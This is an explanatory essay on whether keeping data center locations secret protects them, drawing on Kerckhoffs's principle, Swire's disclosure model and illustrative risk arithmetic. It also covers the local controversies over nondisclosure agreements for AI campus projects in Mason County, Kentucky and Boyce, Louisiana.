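# Secrecy of data center locations and the limits of obscurity as a defense

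## What a data center operator can keep secret, and from whom

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computer servers and their power and cooling equipment. Email, banking, streaming video and AI models all run in data centers. Many operators put no sign on the building, file paperwork under other company names and decline to publish addresses. They do this partly for security, since a building is harder to reach for an attacker who does not know where it is. Critics doubt that this secrecy protects data centers, and some think it does harm.

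### What stands on the site

The main part of a data center is the server hall, a large room filled with rows of racks, metal cabinets a little taller than a person. The racks hold the servers, along with equipment for storing data and passing it between machines. Electricity usually comes from the public grid through a substation, which lowers the voltage. If the power fails, batteries supply the hall for the first moments, and then backup generators, most of them diesel, take over. Nearly all the electricity the hall uses ends up as heat, so the rest of the plant is cooling equipment.

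According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*, servers use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data center. Cooling uses from 7% at an efficient large site to more than 30% at a less efficient company facility.

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a primer for the US Congress, describes data centers as small as a closet. Size is usually measured by power, in megawatts (MW). The IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* puts a conventional data center at around 10 to 25 MW, while one built for AI can draw 100 MW, as much as 100,000 households, or more. The largest operators, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, are called hyperscalers, and some of their buildings cover a million square feet.

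Many organizations without a data center rent space for their servers in someone else's, an arrangement called colocation. The Christian Science Monitor's *How your cloud data ended up in one Virginia county* describes a colocation site in Ashburn, Virginia, where several companies keep servers in gated racks. The landlord manages the power and cooling, but its staff have no access to what is on the machines.

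An AI campus is a group of neighboring data center buildings that are run as one site and house chips specialized for AI. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks 96 of them using satellite images and public documents. They range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW. The largest by the power of its computers is Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI puts its computers at 1,037 MW, or just over one gigawatt (GW), which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor and at least as much power as forty conventional data centers use. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50% to that figure.

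An AI campus also uses more power per rack. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts an ordinary rack at about 10 kilowatts and a standard Nvidia rack of 72 AI chips at more than 100 kilowatts. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to water, which flows to rows of large chillers. The chillers have to stand outdoors, where satellites can see them.

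Building a large data center campus can take thousands of people. About 3,000 workers were on site at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025.

### Seven facts, which an operator can lose one at a time

People speak of a "secret data center" as if there were one secret. There are at least seven:

- that the site exists
- where it is
- who owns it
- who uses it, which at a colocation site may mean dozens of tenants
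- what chips it holds
- how much power it draws
- its inner layout, meaning which equipment stands in which room and how people get to it

An operator can disclose some of these facts and keep others secret. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) names the Wisconsin town where the company was building an AI campus, prints an aerial view, and gives the size as 315 acres, with three buildings and 1.2 million square feet. Microsoft deliberately made the campus's existence, location and owner public, but those figures don't show what each room contains.

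The identity of a data center's users can stay secret long after its location is well known. Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using a finished data center. The landlord in Ashburn let a newspaper photograph its general manager at the gate without exposing anything about the tenants' data. US federal agencies, which a county official there called the world's largest cloud customer, did not have to report which cloud company they used.

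Operators also rarely volunteer how much power their data centers draw. The US Energy Information Administration once ran a pilot survey of energy use at 50 data centers and got nine replies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some operators that didn't reply may have been indifferent to the survey rather than secretive. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) states that there are no comprehensive statistics on how much electricity data centers use.

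The seven facts are not fully independent, though. Someone who learns a site's power draw can roughly estimate its computing capacity, which analysts often count in H100-equivalents, units of one Nvidia H100 chip. The estimate can be well off if they don't know which chips the site uses. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle campus draws about a quarter more power than the one in Abilene but has about a fifth less computing capacity (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,019,000), because the two use different chips.

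An operator cannot hide a data center's location from everyone. The builders have to know it, and so does the local utility, since most data centers buy their electricity from one. At some sites the customers must know too. A contributor to the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) pointed out that a "carrier hotel", a building where many telecom companies connect their networks, cannot be secret because every one of those companies sends its own people in to install and repair equipment. An operator can realistically try only to keep the location from people with no business at the site, and hope that the thousands who do have business there don't talk.

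### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security through obscurity, a term security engineers use critically, means relying on an attacker's ignorance of a system for protection. For data centers, this means ignorance of the site's location. In *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, Shirey (2007) defines the term more narrowly, as keeping the design or construction of a security mechanism secret, and adds that cryptographers discredited the approach long ago. An unlisted building wouldn't count under that definition because a street address is not a security mechanism, but the industry applies the term to addresses anyway.

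The objection is much older than computers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military field cipher in *La Cryptographie militaire*. A cipher is a method for scrambling messages, and its key is a short secret, chosen by the users, that determines how the method scrambles a particular message. The second requirement was that the method should not need to be secret, so the enemy could obtain it without doing any damage. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is known. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) quotes a blunter version from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wrote later: "the enemy knows the system."

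Kerckhoffs had a practical reason. An army's cipher depended on tables, codebooks and machines that many people had to carry, so the enemy could capture a copy in any skirmish, even if no one committed treason.

*Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two further reasons why a key makes a better secret than a method. Users can have different keys in different places and at different times, so losing one does limited harm, whereas changing the method is hard. And if they pick the key at random, they can calculate how long an attacker would need to guess it, but nobody can calculate the chance that an attacker works out the method. A key of 128 random bits, for example, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values.

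Try the same tests on a building. Is the address part of the method, or is it the key?

A data center's location is arguably a key. Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, concludes that the exact placement of land mines is certainly "part of the 'key'", which an army has to keep secret. He also thinks Kerckhoffs's principle is hard to apply to physical systems. A cipher's designer can put every necessary secret into one short number, but an airline has dozens of secrets spread among different groups of people and no way to combine them. The Princeton post makes a related point about a troopship crossing an ocean. The navy has to keep the route secret because encryption can't protect a ship and it has no better option.

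But an address makes a poor key, because the operator cannot change it and everyone who has ever worked on the site knows it, which is the situation Kerckhoffs warned about. There is no way to calculate how long a search would take, and for a very large site the number of places with enough power may be small. The troopship's route also stops mattering once the ship has docked, while a data center has to stay hidden for as long as it stands. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, says that secrets once lost are lost forever, and this clearly applies to the location of a building that cannot move. DatacenterDynamics' *Come on, you can't hide a data center* calls obscurity a "dud strategy" in cyberspace and argues that there is no reason to expect it to work better in the physical world.

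It is easy to read more into Kerckhoffs's principle than is there. The principle does not require anyone to publish anything. As Schneier explains in the earlier essay, it requires only that security not depend on the secrecy. An operator who leaves the sign off a building, and whose fences, guards and spare sites would do their job just as well with the sign up, has not violated it. CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, from a security research center at Purdue University, defends obscurity on roughly these terms: it adds to the work an attacker must do, and the extra probing may give the attacker away, but nobody should use it as the primary protection. The real disagreement about buildings, then, is over how much work a missing address adds, and for whom. (The legal scholar Peter Swire has a general model of when secrecy helps a defender.)

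### Who might come looking

A vandal or an angry protester has perhaps an afternoon, a phone and a car. A data center may be easiest to hide from someone like this who acts on impulse from far away, but much of the anger is local. Lawson and colleagues report growing opposition to new data centers, especially in the communities that would host them, and a person who has attended a public meeting about a nearby project already knows where it is.

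The lone bomber has more time, weeks or months, but still little beyond a search engine and a vehicle. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2021 that a supporter of a Texas militia group had pleaded guilty to plotting to blow up an Amazon data center in Ashburn. A hidden address ought to be most likely to stop this kind of attacker. Even Schneier, who is skeptical of secrecy, grants in his 2004 essay that it keeps information from "dumb" terrorists, those who could not work it out for themselves.

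Thieves who want a data center's equipment need to know which room it is in as well as which building. *Secret data center locations*, published by the directory site Data Center Map, argues that data center break-ins appear to be the work of people with inside knowledge, not just an address found online. Data Center Map lists data center addresses, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning holds up because a thief with a source on the staff can also get the address from that source.

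A foreign intelligence service can spend years studying a data center, with salaried analysts, satellite images and money to recruit insiders. The location matters little to such a service, which will care more about who uses the site, what chips are there and how the inside is laid out. It needs insiders to learn those things. Epoch AI notes that building a gigawatt campus involves thousands of workers from many organizations, and that vetting them all is hard.

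Armed forces have the most resources of anyone, including their own reconnaissance, and can draw up a list of targets long before a war. The danger from them is no longer hypothetical, as the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* mentions that data centers "have been targeted in conflict zones". A military planning a strike from a distance can do without most of the seven facts, but it needs the location, as does a lone bomber. The military will almost certainly find it and the bomber might not, so the value of hiding an address depends on who is looking.

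Defenders and critics of keeping data center locations secret mostly agree that secrecy should not be the main defense. They disagree about the facts, namely how easily an outsider can find a site that its operator wants hidden, whether a hidden address has ever stopped an attack or would stop one, and whether anyone can hide the largest sites, the AI campuses that draw a gigawatt.

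## The case for keeping locations quiet

Operators were concealing data centers long before any were built for AI. *Buildings house secret servers that keep the Internet running* (Keen, 2011) describes a former printing plant in Chicago that its owner believed to be the world's largest repository of servers. Plaques outside still identified it as a printing plant, and a small sign at the back named the landlord, Digital Realty Trust, but not its business. A tourist photographing the building thought it was vacant.

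Apple's rural data center in North Carolina had no sign either, although one of Keen's interviewees said "everybody knows what it is". *Anonymity or Visibility?* (2022), from Kao Data, a British company that rents out data center space, describes the traditional approach as using a nondescript warehouse in a remote place or on an old industrial estate and hoping to stay off Google Earth. ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard of recommended security practice, advises that sensitive buildings be unobtrusive.

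### What the companies tell the public

Amazon is the strictest of the large cloud companies. Its cloud arm, AWS, keeps data center locations "strictly confidential to maintain the security and privacy of customer data." Customers choose a region to run their software in, but the region's name gives only the general area. They can get slightly more detail about the general location from an audit report. According to a separate AWS security FAQ, only employees and contractors with "an approved business need to be on-site" get the address. An older version of the policy, which DatacenterDynamics quoted and criticized, mentioned only people within Amazon who had a "legitimate business need" to know.

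AWS doesn't give customers tours of its data centers. It says that each one serves many customers, so a tour for one would bring a stranger physically close to the others' machines. It offers a digital tour instead, and outside auditors check that the security measures exist and work. Some customers also want addresses for disaster planning, because a company that keeps two copies of its records needs to know that one flood can't destroy both. AWS tells them to spread their work across its "availability zones", which are physically separate groups of data centers, and otherwise to rely on its assurances and the auditors'.

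Microsoft describes its data centers as "nondescript buildings" in its account of their physical security, though it has also announced at least one AI campus with an aerial photograph. Google is more open and lists its own data centers, including some still in development, mostly by county or state. A very large building in a rural county will not be hard to find, even though a county is a large area to search.

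These differences seem to be fairly new, or at least to vary between parts of the same company. ITPro Today's *WikiLeaks Publishes What It Says Is a List of Amazon Data Centers* reported in 2018 that the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Google all published regions but never specific cities. It also called AWS more secretive than most.

Much of the secrecy protects customers. Digital Realty's executive in Chicago would not name the building's tenants and said only that they included financial, internet and telecom companies. Kao Data says anonymity still matters to customers that handle classified information, work in highly regulated markets, or think their brand might attract a physical attack. Developers now also ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. According to *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena,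 2026), these agreements are meant to protect the identities of possible tenants, financing terms and engineering designs.

### What operators hope to gain

Secrecy is cheap compared with the data center itself, since leaving the sign off costs nothing. Digital Realty's executive told Keen that a data center cost $600 to $800 per square foot to build, while an ordinary industrial building often cost less than $70 per square foot, including the land. At those prices, a million square feet of data center would cost $600 million to $800 million.

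That holds best for a company like AWS, whose customers use its machines over a network and never need to visit. A colocation landlord has to attract tenants, and ITPro Today called the industry extremely secretive but made an exception for such companies. Kao Data, for example, put green fins on the side of one of its buildings to help it blend into the countryside, and the fins became so recognizable that they are now part of the company's logo.

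Operators also present a hidden address as one protection among several. Microsoft mentions its "nondescript buildings" while describing defense in depth, the principle that an attacker who gets past one protection should run into another. Its other layers run from the edge of the site to the server floor, and AWS describes its own security in much the same way. *Think your data center is more secure than the cloud?* (Darrow, 2015) reports that Amazon's vice president of infrastructure told an Amazon conference about the successive barriers around the company's server halls. Amazon advertised these defenses but refused to say where they were, so in Kerckhoffs's terms it was treating the address as something like a key.

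James Lewis, a security specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, doubted that the address mattered much. He told Keen that the main risk to a data center came over the network, and that an operator that only hid its location was not doing enough. Most defenders of secrecy already accept that hiding the location is not enough. The network risk is a harder objection for them, because a hidden address gives no protection against someone who breaks in through the internet. The case for secrecy therefore has to rest on physical attacks alone.

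Secrecy should work best against people with little time or skill. Peter Swire, who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, compared it to a cheap lock, which may stop a casual intruder but not a professional burglar. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) describes "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who follow someone else's instructions. If a step fails, they may not know what went wrong, and the attack ends. Swire concludes that obscurity has a "practical, albeit limited, benefit" against such attackers. He thinks a defender facing a determined and well-resourced enemy should assume it has no benefit.

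The operator can also hide which customers have servers in a building whose location is public. A person with a grudge against one bank may find a list of every data center in a city and still not know which of them holds the bank's servers. Hiding customers' names probably matters most at colocation sites, but it does nothing to stop an attacker who would accept any data center as a target.

### Swire's model of disclosure

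In a 2004 article, Swire tried to work out when each of two seemingly contradictory slogans is right. Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while an American slogan of the Second World War held that loose lips sink ships. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes his answer, which starts by asking how much disclosing a piece of information would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Combining the two questions gives four cases.

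| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

Publishing a program's source code is the standard example of the open source case, because outsiders can find and fix its mistakes. The position of the traps around an army base belongs in the military case, since the enemy gains from knowing it and the soldiers who need to know have already been briefed. Information sharing covers cases such as a warning about a new kind of attack, which other potential victims need but attackers can also use. Public domain information is so easy to get that publishing it again changes little.

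The second part of the model explains why secrets wear out. Swire's example in the 2001 draft is a pit in a path, covered with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in. The second will walk around it if the first survived to tell the tale, or if the hole is now plain to see. The owner can restore the surprise by filling in the pit and digging another somewhere else. A hidden feature, in other words, protects best against what Swire calls a first-time attack, and how long it goes on protecting depends on five things:

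- how well it stops a first attack
- how many attacks there are
- how much attackers learn from each one
- how easily they pass on what they learn
- whether the defender can change the feature between attacks

Swire ranks these only as high or low and puts no numbers on them, as Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, points out.

A secret address is a weaker defense against a first attack than a hidden pit, because it has no effect on attackers who have already reached the site. It can only make attackers give up beforehand, take longer or go to the wrong place.

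The number of attacks is more favorable to secrecy. Swire reports that in about 2001 the US military counted more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computer systems. Nobody attacks buildings at that rate, since every attempt means traveling to the site and risking arrest or worse. CITP, in its reply to Swire, sums up his argument as a matter of probing: secrecy does little when an attacker can easily test a system to learn how it works, and makes more sense when testing is impossible, hard or pointless. Attacking a data center is hard, but a person can search for one from home, repeatedly and without risk. So data centers face few attacks, which favors secrecy as it does in the military, but their locations can be probed easily and repeatedly, which undermines secrecy as it does in software.

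Defenders also find it hard to know how much attackers have learned from their search. Shostack thought that Swire underestimated this difficulty even for computers, and warned that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions, for example by assuming that attackers need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed that the amount was often hard to estimate. It is harder still for the operator of a data center. Someone defending a network can at least record the probes that reach it, but an attacker who finds a data center in a public document or a satellite image may not come near it until the day of the attack.

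Sharing is easier still. Unskilled hackers often fail because they can't carry out the instructions that a skilled one wrote, but an address needs no skill to use. One person can do the difficult part, and everyone who reads the result can drive there. The damage from a single disclosure is more limited than in software, though. A hacker who works out how to break into one copy of a popular program may be able to break into millions of others, and a person who discovers the location of one data center has discovered one location. (A leaked list of sites is another matter.)

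The last item on Swire's list counts heavily against addresses as secrets, since an operator can't move the building after a leak. The tenant's name is a better secret by this test, because a tenant can move its servers to another site, at some expense, and an attacker with last year's information will then go to the wrong place.

All this concerns what attackers gain. The other half of the model asks whether disclosure would help the defense, and for software there is a serious argument that it does. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, built what they describe as the first rigorous model of it. Hackers in their model choose between an open system, which costs nothing to examine, and a closed one, which costs something. Good hackers report the flaws they find and bad ones exploit them, and the bad ones usually have more to gain. If several hackers examine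 the same system, the chance that hacker *i* is the first to find a flaw is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = *w*(*s<sub>i</sub>*) / [*w*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *w*(*s<sub>n</sub>*)]

where *s* is a hacker's skill and *w* is a weight that rises with it. Three hackers with weights of 3, 1 and 1 would have chances of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

The effort of examining a closed system deters good hackers more than bad ones, because good hackers expect a smaller reward. Park and Park prove that, given enough hackers, bad ones are more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The number of hackers need not be large. If an average of five hackers examine a system, the chance that none does is below 0.7%.

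The proof doesn't apply to addresses, because it depends on people who look for weaknesses to get them fixed. Few people hunt for unmarked data centers to warn the owner, and an owner who was warned could do little about the location anyway. One part of the argument does apply. If searching takes effort, the people with the least to gain will drop out first, so a hidden site will get fewer unwelcome visitors than a listed one, but those who find it will tend to be more determined and more dangerous.

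Swire concluded that secrecy suits settings in which the defenders can recognize one another and someone has the authority to order improvements. A data center comes close, because one company decides who gets in and what to fix. An address that is hard to find therefore belongs in the military case, and the operator is right to keep it secret. If attackers can find the address easily, it belongs in the public domain, where hiding it does little good. The same company may have addresses of both kinds.

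Aitel (2004), a security specialist, objected to Swire's comparison of buildings with software. In a reply on the Full Disclosure mailing list, he called the article "academic fluff" and argued that analogies between the physical world and information don't work, because people notice when someone steals their chair but may not notice when someone hacks their computer. Swire answered that computer attacks are often more numerous, teach attackers more and spread faster, but that some physical situations have the same features. Protecting the address of a data center seems to be one of these situations, at least in part. An operator would notice an attack on the building but, as with a hacked computer, may never know that someone has found the address.

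### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how much an address might be worth. The chance of a successful attack in a given year is the chance that someone tries, times the chance that they find the site, times the chance that they get past its defenses:

P(success) = P(tries) × P(finds) × P(gets past)

Publishing the address sets the middle term to 1. The table applies this to the attackers from the previous section. The percentages are invented to show how the terms interact, not to estimate real risk. For the intelligence service, "gets past" means obtaining what it was after.

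| Attacker | Tries | Finds | Gets past | Success, address hidden | Success, address public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandal from far away | 20% | 25% | 10% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Lone bomber | 1% | 50% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Thief with a source inside | 2% | 95% | 10% | 0.19% | 0.2% |
| Foreign intelligence service | 10% | 100% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Armed forces | 1% | 100% | 90% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Publishing the location quadruples the vandal's chance of success and doubles the bomber's. It hardly changes the thief's, and makes no difference to the intelligence service or the armed forces.

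Revealing a site's location multiplies the chance of a successful attack by 1 / P(finds), whatever the other two terms are. The absolute increase is P(tries) × P(gets past) × [1 − P(finds)], which is close to zero if the defenses stop nearly everyone. Secrecy is therefore most useful where the other defenses are weak. Fences and guards are weakest against an army that can strike from a distance. Secrecy would help a great deal there if it worked, but an army is also the attacker most likely to find the site.

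Suppose that a successful act of vandalism costs the operator $50,000 and a successful bombing costs $100 million. Hiding the address then saves an average of $750 a year on vandalism (1.5% of $50,000) and $100,000 a year on bombings (0.1% of $100 million). Nearly all the benefit comes from preventing an attack that would probably never happen anyway. This makes it hard to prove that secrecy works, since we would expect years without a bombing whether or not the address was hidden. But leaving the sign off the building would still be worthwhile if it saved only $10,000 a year on bombings, a tenth of this estimate.

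An attacker who wants to hurt one particular company has to find the data centers and know which one the company uses. If a district has ten data centers, all listed in public directories, and the company's servers are in only one, an attacker who picks a building at random has a 10% chance of getting the right one. Not knowing which building to attack makes the company safer, but it doesn't protect the other nine buildings, because an attacker who guesses wrong may still damage one of them.

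The formula treats the three terms as separate, but in practice a change in one can affect the others. Some people who would attack a listed site may never start planning if they can't find it. If publishing the address raised the share of years in which a vandal tries from 20% to 30%, the vandal's chance of success would go from 0.5% to 3%, a sixfold increase instead of a fourfold one. Openness can also deter attackers. Swire observes that they can see a high wall from far away and decide it isn't worth the trouble, which is a reason to advertise strong defenses. And a vandal who can't find one company's building may go to another's, which makes the first operator safer but not data centers as a whole.

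Secrecy may also weaken the other defenses. Park and Park mention a worry among security experts that the owners of secret systems grow careless about fixing them. Suppose the operator in the table neglects its other protections because it trusts the hidden address, and the bomber's chance of getting past them rises from 20% to 40%. The bomber's overall chance of success is then 1% × 50% × 40%, or 0.2%, the same as with a public address and well-maintained defenses.

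## The case against secrecy

Some of the harshest critics of hidden addresses work in or write about the data center industry. They think outsiders can find the sites anyway, so operators gain little by keeping the locations secret. People who live near planned data centers instead object that operators and local officials withhold information from them until it is too late to matter.

### An open secret

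When Sune Christesen launched the directory Data Center Map, several companies complained that it was exposing a secret and endangering their security. Christesen was surprised, because the listings had come from operators and public sources. Data Center Map still agreed to hide exact locations on request. In 2009 it showed about 5% of its data centers at a reference point instead of their real position, and most of those belonged to a few large providers.

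Christesen thought only a very small colocation site could stay hidden. Many companies sell services from a large site, and some of them publish its location or would tell anyone who pretended to be a customer. Several of the industry's most important buildings are named after their street addresses.

A DatacenterDynamics writer covered a British data center whose spokesman wouldn't name the site but described its history in enough detail for the writer to find the name with Google. When the name appeared in the article, the spokesman phoned and asked the writer to remove it for security reasons. The writer offered to cut the history too, but the spokesman wanted to keep it, though any reader could have used it to find the site the same way.

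Both critics suspect that the secrecy is partly marketing. Christesen calls it a "cheap marketing stunt" that may make customers feel safer, and DatacenterDynamics suggests that Amazon's silence helps it sell the idea of a cloud with no physical form. Neither has much evidence of the companies' motives. Christesen also admits that some customers demand a secret location, and secrecy promised to those customers isn't a stunt.

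The critics have a stronger case when they say that a determined person will find a large data center. But a journalist and the founder of a directory are better at finding one than most people, and defenders of secrecy are mostly concerned with less persistent attackers.

Secrecy about a data center's location becomes a weaker defense as the building ages, because the operator can't replace a leaked address as it could a leaked key. Suppose a site's location has a 5% chance (an invented figure) each year of appearing somewhere a casual searcher would see it. The chance that the site is still obscure after *n* years is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 60% after ten years and 36% after twenty. A key with the same annual risk, replaced every January, would have a 95% chance of staying secret through any given year, however old the system was.

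Customers may also need to know a data center's location. In *an over-the-top data center*, a 2008 thread on the NANOG mailing list, a network engineer favored publishing locations and mocked the idea that attackers would overlook a big downtown building with no windows. The engineer also argued that many customers need "physical diversity", meaning connections that run along separate routes. A company may pay for two network lines so that it stays online if one fails. If both lines pass through the same building or trench, a single accident can cut them both, so the company has to check the routes.

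AWS's assurances about its availability zones cover only its own buildings. A customer that keeps the main copy of its data with one provider and its backup with another needs to know how far apart the two companies' buildings are. In Ashburn, some competitors' data centers are across an intersection from each other.

Some customers also need an address for paperwork. DatacenterDynamics describes one who told an Amazon forum that the software company SAP would not issue a license without the street address where its program would run. Others buy cloud services in a particular country because rules require them to keep their data there, and the writer asked how they could verify the location without an address. An outside auditor could probably confirm the country without publishing the street, so this argument is weaker than the one about backups.

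### Operators put their names on the buildings

By 2023 many operators had stopped trying to look anonymous. Data Center Frontier's *Signs of the Times* (2023) describes large signs at new campuses in Virginia and California, and buildings with logos and colored façades. Equinix, a large colocation company, had never put its name on its data centers in Ashburn. For a new one there, it asked the county to allow signs of up to 188 square feet, three times the standard 63, and got approval for two of 100 square feet each. It later won approval for colored lights, including green for St. Patrick's Day.

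Data Center Frontier gives three reasons for the change. Operators were building large campuses with their own fences and gates, which gave them enough control over who came in that they worried less about displaying a logo. Competition had grown as investors funded new companies, so a recognizable name was worth more. Residents were also asking harder questions about what was going up near them, and code names and silence no longer satisfied them.

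The first reason is the most relevant to security because it suggests that some operators had used obscurity as a substitute for physical protection and stopped once they had that protection. But the companies putting up signs are mostly landlords looking for tenants, and in a place as well known as Ashburn, a sign reveals little. It also names only the landlord, so the tenants can stay anonymous.

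### What local officials sign

The neighbors complain mostly about the year or two before construction. According to a consultant quoted by Saxena, a developer usually contacts a town's economic development office while still comparing sites. It asks the officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) before it shares its plans. The officials learn something about the project, though not always who is behind it, and promise to keep it from everyone outside the talks, including the people who elected them. The two sides then negotiate land, tax breaks, water and power, typically under a code name.

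*How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025), from NBC News, reviews more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies hiding the real developer. Many of the agreements required the local government to release as few records as the law allowed and to warn the company of any records request so it had a "reasonable opportunity to prevent disclosure." Some ran for years after the first proposal. In Pima County, Arizona, elected supervisor Matt Heinz said he learned that an NDA covered him when a developer's spokesperson phoned to accuse him of breaking it.

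Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found NDAs in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers. Bonds thinks this is an undercount because some governments may define the agreements in ways that let them avoid disclosure.

Residents often hear of a project only when it needs a public decision, such as a zoning change. An account from the Minnesota House of Representatives quotes a Pine Island resident who learned of a data center in September 2025, four months before the city approved it. The city and the developer had known for more than two years. In Farmington, Minnesota, the public didn't know until an application was before the city council. Residents of Hermantown, where an NDA covered a proposed Google data center, found out through a public records request. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On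 Local Officials* (2026) reports that NDAs hid four of Wisconsin's seven major projects, and that some officials knew more than a year ahead. By the time residents find out, officials may have settled the tax breaks and land deals, leaving the public able to do little except try to stop the project.

### Mason County, Kentucky

Mason County is a rural county of 16,900 people on the Ohio River. In the fall of 2024, county officials began urging landowners outside Maysville to sell for a development of about 5,000 acres. Thirty farmers and landowners met in a neighbor's garage in July 2025 to compare what they had heard, according to Forward Kentucky's *Kentucky county wants residents to sell their land*. Nobody quite knew what the development was, who owned it or when it would come.

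In March, three of the buyer's representatives offered Timothy Grosser, a doctor who also farms, $10 million for his family's 250 acres, 35 times what he paid in 1988. One said he represented a "Fortune 100 company" but would not name it or give his own name. He then produced an NDA. If Grosser signed, he would learn a little about the project's purpose, size and timing, but not the company's name, and he could not discuss the details with anyone else. Grosser refused to sign or sell. Five months later, officials told a public meeting that the county was a possible site for a data center.

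Twenty owners received offers, and 18 signed contracts to sell if the project went ahead. The Huddleston family agreed to $60,000 an acre, while Grosser's offer worked out to $40,000 an acre. After learning from neighbors that the land was for a data center, the family asked the county's industrial development authority to release them from the sale and its confidentiality clause.

Any money a company saves by hiding its name while buying thousands of acres comes at the expense of the sellers, who find it harder to compare offers. A farmer who learns that one of the world's richest companies needs a particular field will ask for more money, but the Mason County offers were already well above the market price, and Tyler McHugh, the authority's director, confirmed that the developer could easily build around Grosser. The Huddlestons objected to how the buyer would use the land, which they hadn't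 known when they signed, and weren't asking for a better price.

McHugh said he would like to tell the public everything, but that it would end up on Facebook and "become a huge mess", and companies don't want to deal with that. He had reason to worry about losing the project, because the county had lost more than 5% of its jobs since 2018 and he expected the data center to add about 400 well-paid ones. At a hearing in December 2025, he called the company's search for a site a "competitive process" and said he could have kept even the city and county commissioners out of it (WEKU, 2025). John Estill, the county attorney, had signed an NDA too. He told Kainz that the county's leaders would rather not be bound by one, but that signing was the only way for elected officials to stay informed.

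Jennifer Setty-Botkin, who lives across the road from one of the sellers, asked for the county's records. The county refused, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-265* (2025) upheld the refusal. Kentucky's open records law exempts records about a business's prospective location if no one has publicly documented the company's interest in it. NBC News asked the city of Maysville for the NDAs themselves, and the Attorney General's *25-ORD-332* (2025) upheld the city's refusal on the same ground, but found that the city had broken the law by failing to explain it properly. Banning NDAs would therefore have let Mason County's officials talk, but would not by itself have made their records public.

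Residents learned the project's size from the records of a local power cooperative, which listed a new customer that wanted 2.2 GW by 2031. That is more than twice the power of the computers at Amazon's New Carlisle campus. The county gave final approval to the rezoning in May 2026, according to WEKU's *Mason County gives final approval on rezoning properties for data center construction* (2026). At the meeting, an attorney for one group asked what the benefit to the county was, and "where is that in writing?"

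### Boyce, Louisiana

Applied Digital, a Dallas company, is building a $3.6 billion data center campus in Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people in Rapides Parish. The campus will draw 300 MW in its first phase. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), a story first reported by the Gulf States Newsroom, describes how the town found out about the project.

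Members of the state's economic development agency signed the first NDAs in December 2024. Every member of the state-created local board that negotiated the deal signed one in January 2026. The parish assessor and at least five state senators also signed. The agreements called the campus "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". Residents began hearing rumors in late 2025, but those who asked got no answer or were told the details were confidential. The board approved the deal with little discussion at a public meeting on April 23, 2026, and the state announced it in May, 17 months after the first NDAs.

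At a town hall in June, residents asked how the campus would affect their water and electricity. Officials and company representatives said an outside firm had studied the environmental effects and found them negligible, but then admitted that the public would not see the study. People booed, and some shouted, "They signed an NDA!"

Susan Bourgeois, who heads the state agency, said that companies would not share their plans without NDAs and that the agreements let the agency bring more people into the talks. Estill had said much the same in Kentucky. An official who refuses to sign may well learn less, but informing officials does nothing for residents if the officials can't tell them what they learned.

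Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, said NDAs help prevent insider trading. The company is publicly traded, and a new campus can move its share price. An official who hears about the deal early and buys shares could break insider trading rules without realizing it, especially if they have never dealt with such rules. An NDA makes clear that the information is confidential. This is a good reason for secrecy until the company announces the project, but it doesn't explain why residents still couldn't read an environmental study a month later.

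Cummins admitted that an NDA "just feels sneaky to people" and said he would love to do without them. He said his company generally lets local officials decide how to involve the public. But Ralph Hennessy, the director of the local board, said Applied Digital had required the NDAs, so the officials it relied on to inform the public had promised not to.

Kenny Havard, the president of nearby West Feliciana Parish, chose not to use NDAs for a $10 billion data center being built there. The parish posted the water and power agreements, the land appraisals and the complete signed deal on its website. Residents still worry about water, noise and tax breaks, but they can look up the details of the tax breaks. At least one developer was therefore willing to accept this much disclosure, for a project almost three times as expensive as the one in Boyce, though others might not be.

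### How much of this is about security?

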